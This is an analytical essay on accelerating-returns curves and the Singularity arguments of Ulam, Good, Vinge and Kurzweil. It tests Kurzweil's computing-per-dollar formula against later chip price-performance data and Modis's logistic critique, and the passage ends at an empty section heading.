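# Accelerating-returns curves and the trend arguments used in AI risk forecasting

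## Where the curves came from and how to read them

Accelerating-returns curves are charts of fast technological growth, most often in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. In some versions the growth keeps getting faster. The name comes from the "law of accelerating returns" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technology speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued from such growth that machines would match the human mind within decades and then surpass it. Vinge and Kurzweil call this event the Singularity, roughly the point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level makes change too fast or too strange to foresee.

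AI risk forecasters now extend other trend lines: the computation used to train a model, the length of tasks it can finish, and its test scores. These forecasts also go from a line on a chart to a claim about what machines will be able to do.

### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave no rate or date in that sentence and did not mention thinking machines. Just before it, he described von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

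Ulam wrote the sentence from memory, in his own words, in an article whose first draft was "written in haste", as Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) nevertheless presents it as von Neumann's own words and takes it to include the claim that progress is exponential. Ulam's report doesn't establish whether von Neumann made that claim. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than simply growing to infinity. We don't know whether Ulam had this technical sense in mind.

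In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". Much of the paper deals with how a brain might store and recall meaning, because he thought the designers would need a better understanding of brains or thought. Good finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. That was a year before Gordon Moore published his first observation on the growing number of components on a chip, so the idea of machines designing ever better machines is older than the most famous hardware curve.

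Vinge gave the event its name when he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, the earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. There he compared what lies beyond greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, partly as a novelist, that nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same dictionary entry, he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge expected this because technology would create something smarter than a human being.

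Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that, as an inventor in the 1970s, he concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model technology trends so that he could time his own products to the market. He set out the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in a 2001 essay and illustrated the 2005 book with many charts. He defined the Singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he put it at about 2045. He defined a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for his or her own life, though the word more usually means a person who expects the Singularity within decades and thinks it should shape what we do now. *The Singularity* (2005), a review in Washington Monthly,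 called the trends "pretty indisputable", and the reviewer added that he had agreed before he opened the book.

### Vinge's argument of 1993

The most compact early version of the argument is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio in March 1993. It begins with hardware, which he wrote had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for some decades. He didn't chart the curve or give a doubling time, and cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) for the evidence.

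In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants disagreed about how far hardware was from equaling the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that it would take 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

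Vinge thought that matching the brain's hardware would not be enough. He expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so a machine with a mind would probably arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain. Once a human-equivalent machine existed, though, he saw little doubt that a more intelligent one would follow shortly. He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world, and he thought a faster and better mind would gain a similar advantage over people.

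An AI program was only one of his routes. He also thought large computer networks might "wake up", people might join with computers so closely that they would count as superhuman, and biology might improve the human brain. All but the biological route depended on the hardware curve.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This range doesn't quite fit his own reasoning. His estimate of ten to forty years for equal hardware, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032. The range for superhuman minds is almost the same, and at the late end it leaves no time for the false starts in software.

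Vinge also named a sign that would count against him. If the brain is far more powerful than Moravec supposed, or if the philosophers who doubt machine minds are right, hardware performance should begin to level off in the early 2000s. In a second version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he explains more plainly that people would fail to automate the design work that further improvement needs. The result would be very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, but also the end of progress. Few forecasters in this field have given their critics such a test. But the test is loose, because Vinge did not say which measure of hardware he meant (speed, component count, cost per calculation) or how long a flattening would have to last.

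Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) revised the warning signs in his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. The revised signs are that large software projects fail, demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law, and software proves too weak to support radical hardware research. By then he thought the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe.

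### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows exponentially, by a constant factor per year, therefore rises the same distance each year on a logarithmic axis and forms a straight line. The steepness of the line gives the doubling time. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that grows tenfold in five years doubles every year and a half.

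A straight line indicates exponential growth when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear. When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means that one quantity varies as a power of the other, so it is not evidence of exponential growth. Kurzweil's charts of computing use a logarithmic scale only on the vertical axis, while his chart of evolutionary milestones uses one on both axes.

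Exponential growth plotted on a linear axis looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Kurzweil illustrates this with a pond where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of the water when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they fill the pond. He calls the bend where such a trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve" and says technology is now reaching it.

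The bend, or "knee," in an exponential curve comes from how the curve is plotted. The blog post *Singularity is Near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed that the knee always seems to lie in the recent past, and that plotting the curve again five years later moves it forward by five years. On any linear plot, an exponential curve is at one eighth of its final height three doublings before the right-hand edge, so the steep part always fills the last stretch of the chart. On a logarithmic axis the knee disappears. A reader replied under the post that Kurzweil meant his own graphs with their particular scales, but this rather supports Jurvetson's point, because a knee whose position depends on the choice of scale cannot show that the present is a special moment.

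Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. On a chart that spans ten tenfold steps, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 3 per cent of the chart's height. An error of that size may matter little for forecasting dates, since under exponential growth it moves the date by only one doubling time. But the errors in this subject are often far larger. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the optimists at the 1992 workshop, with a factor of a thousand to go, would have had to wait about 15 years for a machine equal to the brain, and the pessimists, with a factor of ten billion to go, about 50. The same hardware trend therefore gives a date of 2007 or 2042, depending on a fact about neurons that can't be read from the chart.

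### Four shapes of growth

A trend that looks steady today may belong to any of several curves, which differ in how their growth rate changes. In exponential growth, the rate stays constant. In logistic growth, which follows an S-shaped curve, the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. In double-exponential growth, which Kurzweil reported for computing per dollar, the rate rises by a constant factor each year. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so doubling the quantity doubles the rate.

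In the table all four curves start at 1 and grow at first by about 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Logistic (ceiling at 10) | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
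| 30 | 7.57 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

With t as the year, the logistic curve is 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)), the exponential is e^(t/10), the double-exponential is e^(e^(t/10) − 1), and the hyperbolic is 10/(10 − t).

For the first two years, the curves are too close to distinguish by any realistic measurement. By year 9 the hyperbolic curve is four times as high as the exponential one, and in year 10 its formula divides by zero. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit in before year 10. The double-exponential curve soon becomes enormous, but it has a finite value at every date. On a logarithmic axis both curves bend upward, and the hyperbolic one approaches a vertical line at year 10.

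Only the hyperbolic curve therefore contains a mathematical singularity, and neither Vinge nor Kurzweil relies on one. Vinge said in 2005 that the term did not necessarily mean that anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil explains the word with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, but in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he grants that growth rates stay finite and that the break in history exists only from the point of view of people with present-day minds. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also criticizes the word in its title. It treats the theory as a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow, which is the more useful reading.

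The logistic and exponential columns are the hardest to tell apart, and the difference between them matters most to a sceptic. After nine years they are still only 6 per cent apart, because a ceiling hardly affects growth that is far below it. Kurzweil's pond is a case of logistic growth, since the lily pads stop when they run out of water. Sometimes a forecaster can reason about where the ceiling lies. Psych Web's *Linear vs Exponential Growth* gives the example of solar panels, saying that energy experts expect their output to keep climbing until solar power is the world's dominant source. Often, though, nobody knows where the ceiling is. In the forum discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant calls any growth model without an end inadequate, and another answers that stating how far ahead the forecast reaches is enough. The second position seems right for short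 forecasts. Kurzweil and Vinge looked decades ahead, so they needed a reason to think the ceiling was distant, or to expect a new technology to take over when an old one reached its limit.

### The argument in four steps

Beneath the differences between the authors lies a common form, which has four steps:

1. A measured trend: some quantity, such as calculations per second per dollar, has grown in a regular way.
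2. Its continuation: the quantity will go on growing in that way for long enough to matter.
3. A conversion from the measure to intelligence: a certain amount of the quantity corresponds to a human mind, or to some other level of ability.
4. A feedback: once machines reach that level they speed up the progress that produced them.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits the pattern. AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that the date rests largely on an extrapolation of hardware and a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt human society. The extrapolation covers the trend and its continuation, and the guess is the conversion.

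A forecaster can be right about how fast hardware improves and wrong about how much ability it produces. Vinge himself suggested in 2005 that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of ability, so software would improve at a constant pace even if hardware power grew exponentially, as Kurzweil charted it.

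In Vinge's account, the feedback begins only once a machine of greater than human intelligence exists, so earlier records cannot show it and the case for it has to rest on argument and analogy. Kurzweil thinks the feedback has been at work all along, because every generation of technology has helped to build the next. If he is right, existing data should already curve upward on a logarithmic chart.

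## Kurzweil's law and the curve of computing per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence that the data curve upward is a chart in his 2001 essay. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by date and by price-performance, the number of calculations per second that 1,000 constant dollars would buy. The points followed an upward-bending curve on a logarithmic axis, and Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

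### Forty-nine machines and five paradigms

The chart starts with the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses. These are followed by relay machines, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor computers used in the first space launches, and personal computers built from integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each of these five technologies a paradigm. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last one.

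Kurzweil chose speed per unit of cost over the number of transistors because it captures every kind of improvement. A transistor count misses the gains designers make by getting more work out of the same transistors, for example by keeping frequently used data close to the processor. On his measure, he found that computing power doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

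A critic objected to Kurzweil's choice of 49 "famous" machines. In a reply published by Edge, a website for essays by scientists, Kurzweil asked whether anyone imagined that a calculator from about 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. Nobody does, so the choice of machines doesn't put the overall rise in doubt. But the reply doesn't show that the line really bends upward, because the bend depends on which machines represent each decade. For instance, a few overpriced computers from the middle of the century would pull the line down there and make a straight trend look curved.

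AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reproduces one series by the economist William Nordhaus and another by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, so Kurzweil's list is not the only evidence for the long rise in computing per dollar. AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's graph seems to be off by about seven powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis, such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope or bend.

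### How S-curves could add up to an exponential

In Kurzweil's account, each computing paradigm follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limits, so exponential growth doesn't depend on any single technology improving forever. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could shrink them no further, and transistors replaced them. In 2001 he expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

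Whether such a chain adds up to an exponential depends on how high each curve rises and how long it lasts. Suppose that every paradigm lasts 20 years and ends 1,000 times above the one before. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so computing per dollar doubles every two years on average, and a century of growth looks like a slightly wavy straight line on a logarithmic axis. If each paradigm lasted longer than the last or brought a smaller gain, the line would bend downward, even though a new S-curve always replaced the old one. The line bends upward, as in Kurzweil's chart, only if the paradigms become shorter or their gains larger.

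So new paradigms must keep coming, and they must arrive on time. Kurzweil expects them to because of the feedback in his law. Engineers, for instance, use computers to design better computers. The usual objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, and he illustrates it with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He answers that innovation draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, namely the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety of human ideas and market conditions. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit but puts it beyond this century. The historical support is four changes of paradigm in computing, a small number from which to infer a law.

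### The model of 2001

Kurzweil put the feedback into equations in a sidebar to the essay. V is the power of computing per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = C1·W

W = C2·∫V dt

C1 and C2 are constants. Differentiating the second equation gives dW/dt = C2·V, and putting in the first gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start, and V grows at the same rate. (Kurzweil's integral starts from zero and he includes no W0. Taken literally, W would then stay at zero for ever, so the model needs a little knowledge to begin with.)

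This version has a fixed doubling time, while the doubling time on his chart falls. He therefore added N, the amount of money that people spend on computing, and let it grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N·V, the total computing power that people buy. If N = N0·e^(n·t), then

dW/dt = C1·C2·N0·e^(n·t)·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now C1·C2·N, which rises in step with spending. The solution is

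W = W0·exp[(C1·C2·N0/n)·(e^(n·t) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, with one exponential inside another, and V has the same form.

Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so his expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Because t is squared, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, rather than by the same percentage as it would in a double exponential.

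The slip does not affect his projections, because the formula he fitted to the machines is a true double exponential. But the data from the 49 machines are too scattered to distinguish that formula from a curve with t squared in the exponent. Such a curve can match the formula exactly in 1900, 1950 and 2000 and stay within a factor of about 1.5 of it in between, on a chart that spans fourteen powers of ten. By 2045, it is about 850 times lower than the formula.

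The fit is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which the growth rate of V is proportional to spending. In the fitted formula, this rate rose by a factor of 3.4 between 1900 and 2000, so spending on computing should have risen by the same factor. It surely rose by far more, since the industry went from punched-card tabulators to personal computers in ordinary homes. With realistic spending, the equations produce much more acceleration than the chart shows.

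### What the formula predicted

The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines, with CPS/$1K for calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, is

CPS/$1K = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5, so a $1,000 machine takes about 28 hours to do one calculation. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so a $1,000 machine does 2.5 billion calculations a second. The time it takes for computing per dollar to double halves about every 57 years.

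| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.9 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.7 |

The essay's main dates follow from this formula, including 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy the capacity Kurzweil attributed to a human brain.

The model's later values are hard to test because the kind of calculation changes in 2000. Kurzweil notes beside the model that the data from that year onward assume the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, particularly on partly analog hardware. The formula has no jump at 2000, even though it matches ordinary calculations before that year and represents the cheaper kind after it. Measured in ordinary calculations,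 the prediction for 2026 could therefore be as low as 10^15.

### What a dollar has bought since

The most recent measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the amount buyers paid for them. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a 16-bit operation counts as 16. One dollar (in 2025 prices) bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. That is growth of 49 per cent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

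At the end of 2025, 1,000 dollars bought about 9 × 10^13 calculations per second in 16-bit numbers. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^17, roughly a thousand times more. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two. The gap shrinks to a factor of about ten if ordinary calculations are the right comparison, but the larger gap seems fairer because AI chips are built for neural network arithmetic. Kurzweil plotted notable machines, while Epoch AI averages over everything sold. This difference explains little of the gap, since the best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers only about two and a half times the average. The gap looks smaller when measured in years, because the formula reached the level of today's chips in 2016, which puts the hardware nine or ten years behind the formula.

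The number format matters because chipmakers have moved to shorter numbers, which are faster to process. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that doubling time for the speed of single chips in 16-bit arithmetic, and notes further gains from new number formats and specialized circuits. A record that always uses the fastest available format counts each switch as progress. This is partly justified for neural networks, which tolerate low precision, but formats can't keep getting shorter indefinitely.

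Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also draws on Epoch AI's data, but uses peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic throughout to keep the number format constant. (GPUs are the graphics processors on which developers train most AI systems.) In a chart of this series, the data analyst Steven Ponce puts the best card of 2008 at roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar and the best of 2022 at over 50 billion. For 1,000 dollars, the 2008 figure is 5 × 10^11, slightly above the 3 × 10^11 that Kurzweil's formula gives for that year, seven years after his essay. By 2022, the best card delivered about a hundredth of what the formula gives.

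The economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) used a different method and got results consistent with this. Their paper, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked the cost of computation, accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing. The cost kept falling fast, but the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

Kurzweil published a revised version of the chart in the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). It runs from 1939 to 2023 and plots the best price-performance achieved, in computations per second per constant dollar, though the caption doesn't specify a number format. He moved the early electromechanical machines to a note, where he writes that approximate figures extend the trend back at least to the 1880s. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out. This is a doubling roughly every 1.3 to 1.4 years,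 slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. He describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

The table sets these gains beside the growth that the 2001 formula gives for the same years.

| Period and measure | Measured gain | Gain by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2023, best machines, format not stated (Kurzweil) | 11,200-fold | over 200,000-fold |
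| 2008 to 2022, best GPUs, 32-bit (Ponce) | about 100-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 2016 to 2025, Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, bit-operations (Epoch AI) | 37-fold | about 770-fold |
| Early 2023 to late 2025, average of AI chips sold, bit-operations (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | about 9-fold |

All four measures grew exponentially or nearly so, but fell well short of the formula. Starting from the formula's value for 2000 and doubling it every 1.7 years gives about 10^14 for the end of 2025, very close to what AI chips deliver. Growth over this period was large, but it did not accelerate.

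### What a good fit proves

In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) criticized the way Kurzweil fitted his curves. Kurzweil printed R² beside his exponential fits as a sign of their quality. R², the square of the correlation coefficient, is 1 when two quantities plotted against each other lie exactly on a straight line. Modis pointed out that a steep line and an almost flat one correlate perfectly, even though each describes the other very badly. He recommended measuring the distance between the data and the curve instead, for example with the chi-square statistic.

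His warning is right, though his example is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because a fitting program would not return the flat line as the best fit to the steep one. Kurzweil's own formula is a better example. If we compute its values for 1900 to 2000 and fit an ordinary exponential to them, R² is about 0.98. Yet the fitted exponential is 40 times too low in 2000 and, extended to 2023, 100,000 times too low. Many different curves will give a high R² for any series that climbs steadily through many powers of ten, and they diverge only beyond the data.

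Modis also doubted the double exponential. Kurzweil finds it only when he divides by price, and Modis explained it as the ratio of two logistic curves, one for the rising performance of processors and one for their falling cost. Such a ratio can look like a double exponential for a while and later grow more slowly than a simple exponential. Modis anticipated the slowdown since the mid-2010s rather well, although he gave no date for it.

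### The missing knee and the ceiling

Modis agreed with Jurvetson that an exponential has no real "knee", but he used the supposed knee to estimate how much growth remains. In his view, all natural growth is logistic, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He asked where people would have seen a knee in processes whose ceilings are known or can be estimated. For world population, the knee came at 8 or 28 per cent of the final level, depending on the date chosen for the population explosion. It came at 10 per cent for US oil production and about 3 per cent for transistors on a chip. He concluded that growth from a knee to its ceiling is less than a hundredfold.

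Modis applied the rule to Kurzweil's graph, which put supercomputers at 6 × 10^23 operations per second in 2045. He reasoned that if that point is the knee, their final power must stay below about 10^25 (a full factor of 100 would allow 6 × 10^25), whereas Kurzweil expected 10^50 and more.

Modis narrowed the remaining growth to a factor of 7 to 14 in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), and gave 7 to 10 in *There Will Be No Singularity*. The lower figure follows from the mathematics of logistic curves. A logistic curve differs from the exponential it starts from by 15 per cent once growth has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling, so a process that still looks exponential must have at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it. The upper figure rests on an analogy with a young tree, which rabbits can eat or larger animals can trample while it is below a tenth of its final height. Modis argued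 that no process can seriously affect society before it has completed a tenth of its growth.

Computing is a clear exception. Computers had changed society by 2000, and a dollar now buys tens of thousands of times as much computing as it did then. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching its knee, and by his count price-performance has risen 11,200-fold since. The graphics-card series, which is independent of his work, gained about 100-fold from 2008 to 2022. Modis could answer that the true knee lies later, but if the knee can be moved whenever growth continues, it puts no limit on growth.

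Modis's own fits also show how much a logistic's ceiling depends on the period it is fitted to. A logistic fitted to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion. In the 2012 chapter, Modis also fitted one to population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion around the year 2700, nearly 200 times higher, though he warned that this figure is very uncertain. The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling, so even if all growth is logistic, knowing that doesn't help predict when growth will level off.

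### New paradigms or one larger S-curve

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil wrote that he had made the same point about S-curves himself. His law of accelerating returns covers the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per constant dollar, which pass from one paradigm's S-curve to the next. He dismissed most of Modis's examples, from car accidents to the number of internet users, as measures of something else. He wrote that computing per dollar had not slowed and was still growing faster than exponentially on his chart, which ran to 2008. He calculated from the physics of computation that computing could improve by a further factor of trillions, and noted that it had already improved by that much.

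*Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* gives Kurzweil's sensible answer about the knee of the curve. The early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 machines, and ten years later from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second changed the world. A smooth exponential can therefore have a special moment because of its effects, even though the curve has no bend. But to find that moment, a forecaster has to know how much of the quantity is enough to have those effects, which the curve doesn't show.

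Kurzweil and Modis agree that individual technologies level off and that some final ceiling exists. Modis adds that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. The small curves last longest halfway up the large one and become shorter toward the top. In his example, a laborer on a computer maker's loading dock who sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before can infer that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same quick turnover as a sign of acceleration. The two readings differ on the gain from each new technology, which shrinks near Modis's ceiling but must stay the same or grow under Kurzweil's law.

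Modis also expects long lulls between one S-curve and the next, but a short lull is weak evidence for his view. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A ten-year lull after transistors stopped shrinking, with no replacement in wide use, would strongly support Modis. The evidence for Kurzweil would be strong if doubling times, measured in a fixed number format, fell again across a change of paradigm. So far the record is somewhere in between, because growth has continued but more slowly than in the 1990s.

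Physics can provide evidence about the ceiling that curve-fitting can't. Kurzweil's estimate of how much improvement is still possible is therefore the better kind of argument, but it gives only an upper limit. Growth might stop much earlier because it costs too much or because people no longer want more. Modis gives the example of pocket calculators, which could be made thinner, but nobody asks for thinner ones.

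### How fast forecasts go wrong

In his 2012 chapter, Modis checked two older forecasts against later data. An S-curve he had fitted to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988 put their ceiling at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and later figures confirmed that the rise was over by 1995. A graph of the world's energy sources was less accurate. It showed natural gas steadily replacing oil, but twenty years later coal was keeping its share at the expense of gas. Two cases are too few to show how fast errors grow. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested forecasts on a much larger scale in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They compared six rules, including a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, named after a 1930s aircraft engineer, in which cost falls by a fixed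 percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast, so the error rose much faster than the horizon.

Wright's law also shows that Kurzweil's double exponential depends on costs falling at an exact rate. In his equations V is proportional to all the computing power ever bought, so each doubling of cumulative production halves the cost of a calculation. If each doubling cut the cost by less than half, exponentially growing spending would in the long run produce only an ordinary exponential. If each doubling cut it by more than half, V would become infinite at a finite date.

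Farmer and François Lafond turned the growth of error into a formula in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year brings the average change plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They tested the idea on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, if K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, then

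variance of the forecast error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from estimating the trend from limited data. The second term is larger once τ exceeds m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated slope is the main source of uncertainty.

This illustration uses a 20-year record and K = 0.3 in natural logarithms, which means a typical year ends about a third above or a quarter below the trend. About two in three forecasts should then be too high or too low by no more than the factor given here.

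| Years ahead | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 27 |

Kurzweil had about a century of data in 2001. With the same K, a 25-year forecast should be off by less than a factor of about 5 in two cases out of three, and by more than a factor of about 30 in only one case out of twenty. A result ten times too high for 2026 would be within the ordinary range of error, but one a thousand times too high would be hard to explain by chance. The more likely cause would be the assumption that the growth rate would keep rising.

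## The chart of milestones from early life to the internet

Kurzweil's record of computing per dollar covers little more than a century. To argue that progress has been speeding up for far longer, he included a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer.

Each point on the chart stands for a major event in biology or technology, which Kurzweil counts as a paradigm shift. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The origin of life is at the top left, billions of years ago, and complex cells appeared two billion years after it. At the bottom right, only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points in between all fall close to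 one straight line and include the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), the first primates, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the telephone. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence that biological evolution and human technology form a single accelerating process.

A straight line on two logarithmic axes is a power law, and here the power is close to one, so the wait after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age. The Russian scholar Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a formula to a later version of the chart. He replaced each wait by its inverse, which turns years per milestone into milestones per year, and found

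milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

The formula describes hyperbolic growth, with the rate of milestones becoming infinite in 2029. It gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and about one per thousand years in the year 29. But Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, and Korotayev is amazed that Kurzweil didn't recognize the curve of his own milestones in the graph of 1/x that he prints a few pages later.

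### A doubling every decade

Kurzweil writes that the rate of paradigm shifts is "right now doubling every decade". He presents the chart as evidence of acceleration but credits this figure to "my models", and the chart can't give a fixed doubling time. On a hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever the time left before the final date halves. By Korotayev's formula, a doubling that began in 1829 took 100 years, one that began in 2005 took 12, and the next would take 6. A ten-year doubling time is about right for the years just after the book came out, but not for earlier or later decades.

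The most recent milestones don't show a rate that doubles every decade. In the list that Theodore Modis compiled and Korotayev used, the last three date from about 1900 (modern physics, radio and the airplane), 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 (the internet), so the gaps are 50 and 45 years. If the rate had doubled every decade from 1900 and the next milestone had come in 1950, another would have followed by 1960, and about 22 would have arrived between 1950 and 1995, but the list has only one. Three events are weak evidence for any rate, but they don't support this one.

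Kurzweil's second kind of evidence is the time people take to adopt inventions. Kurzweil (2006) reports that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, while the Web took seven years. That is a large change, but it took place between 1876, when Bell patented the telephone, and the early 1990s, so the speed of adoption doubled about every 40 years on average.

### "Twenty thousand years of progress"

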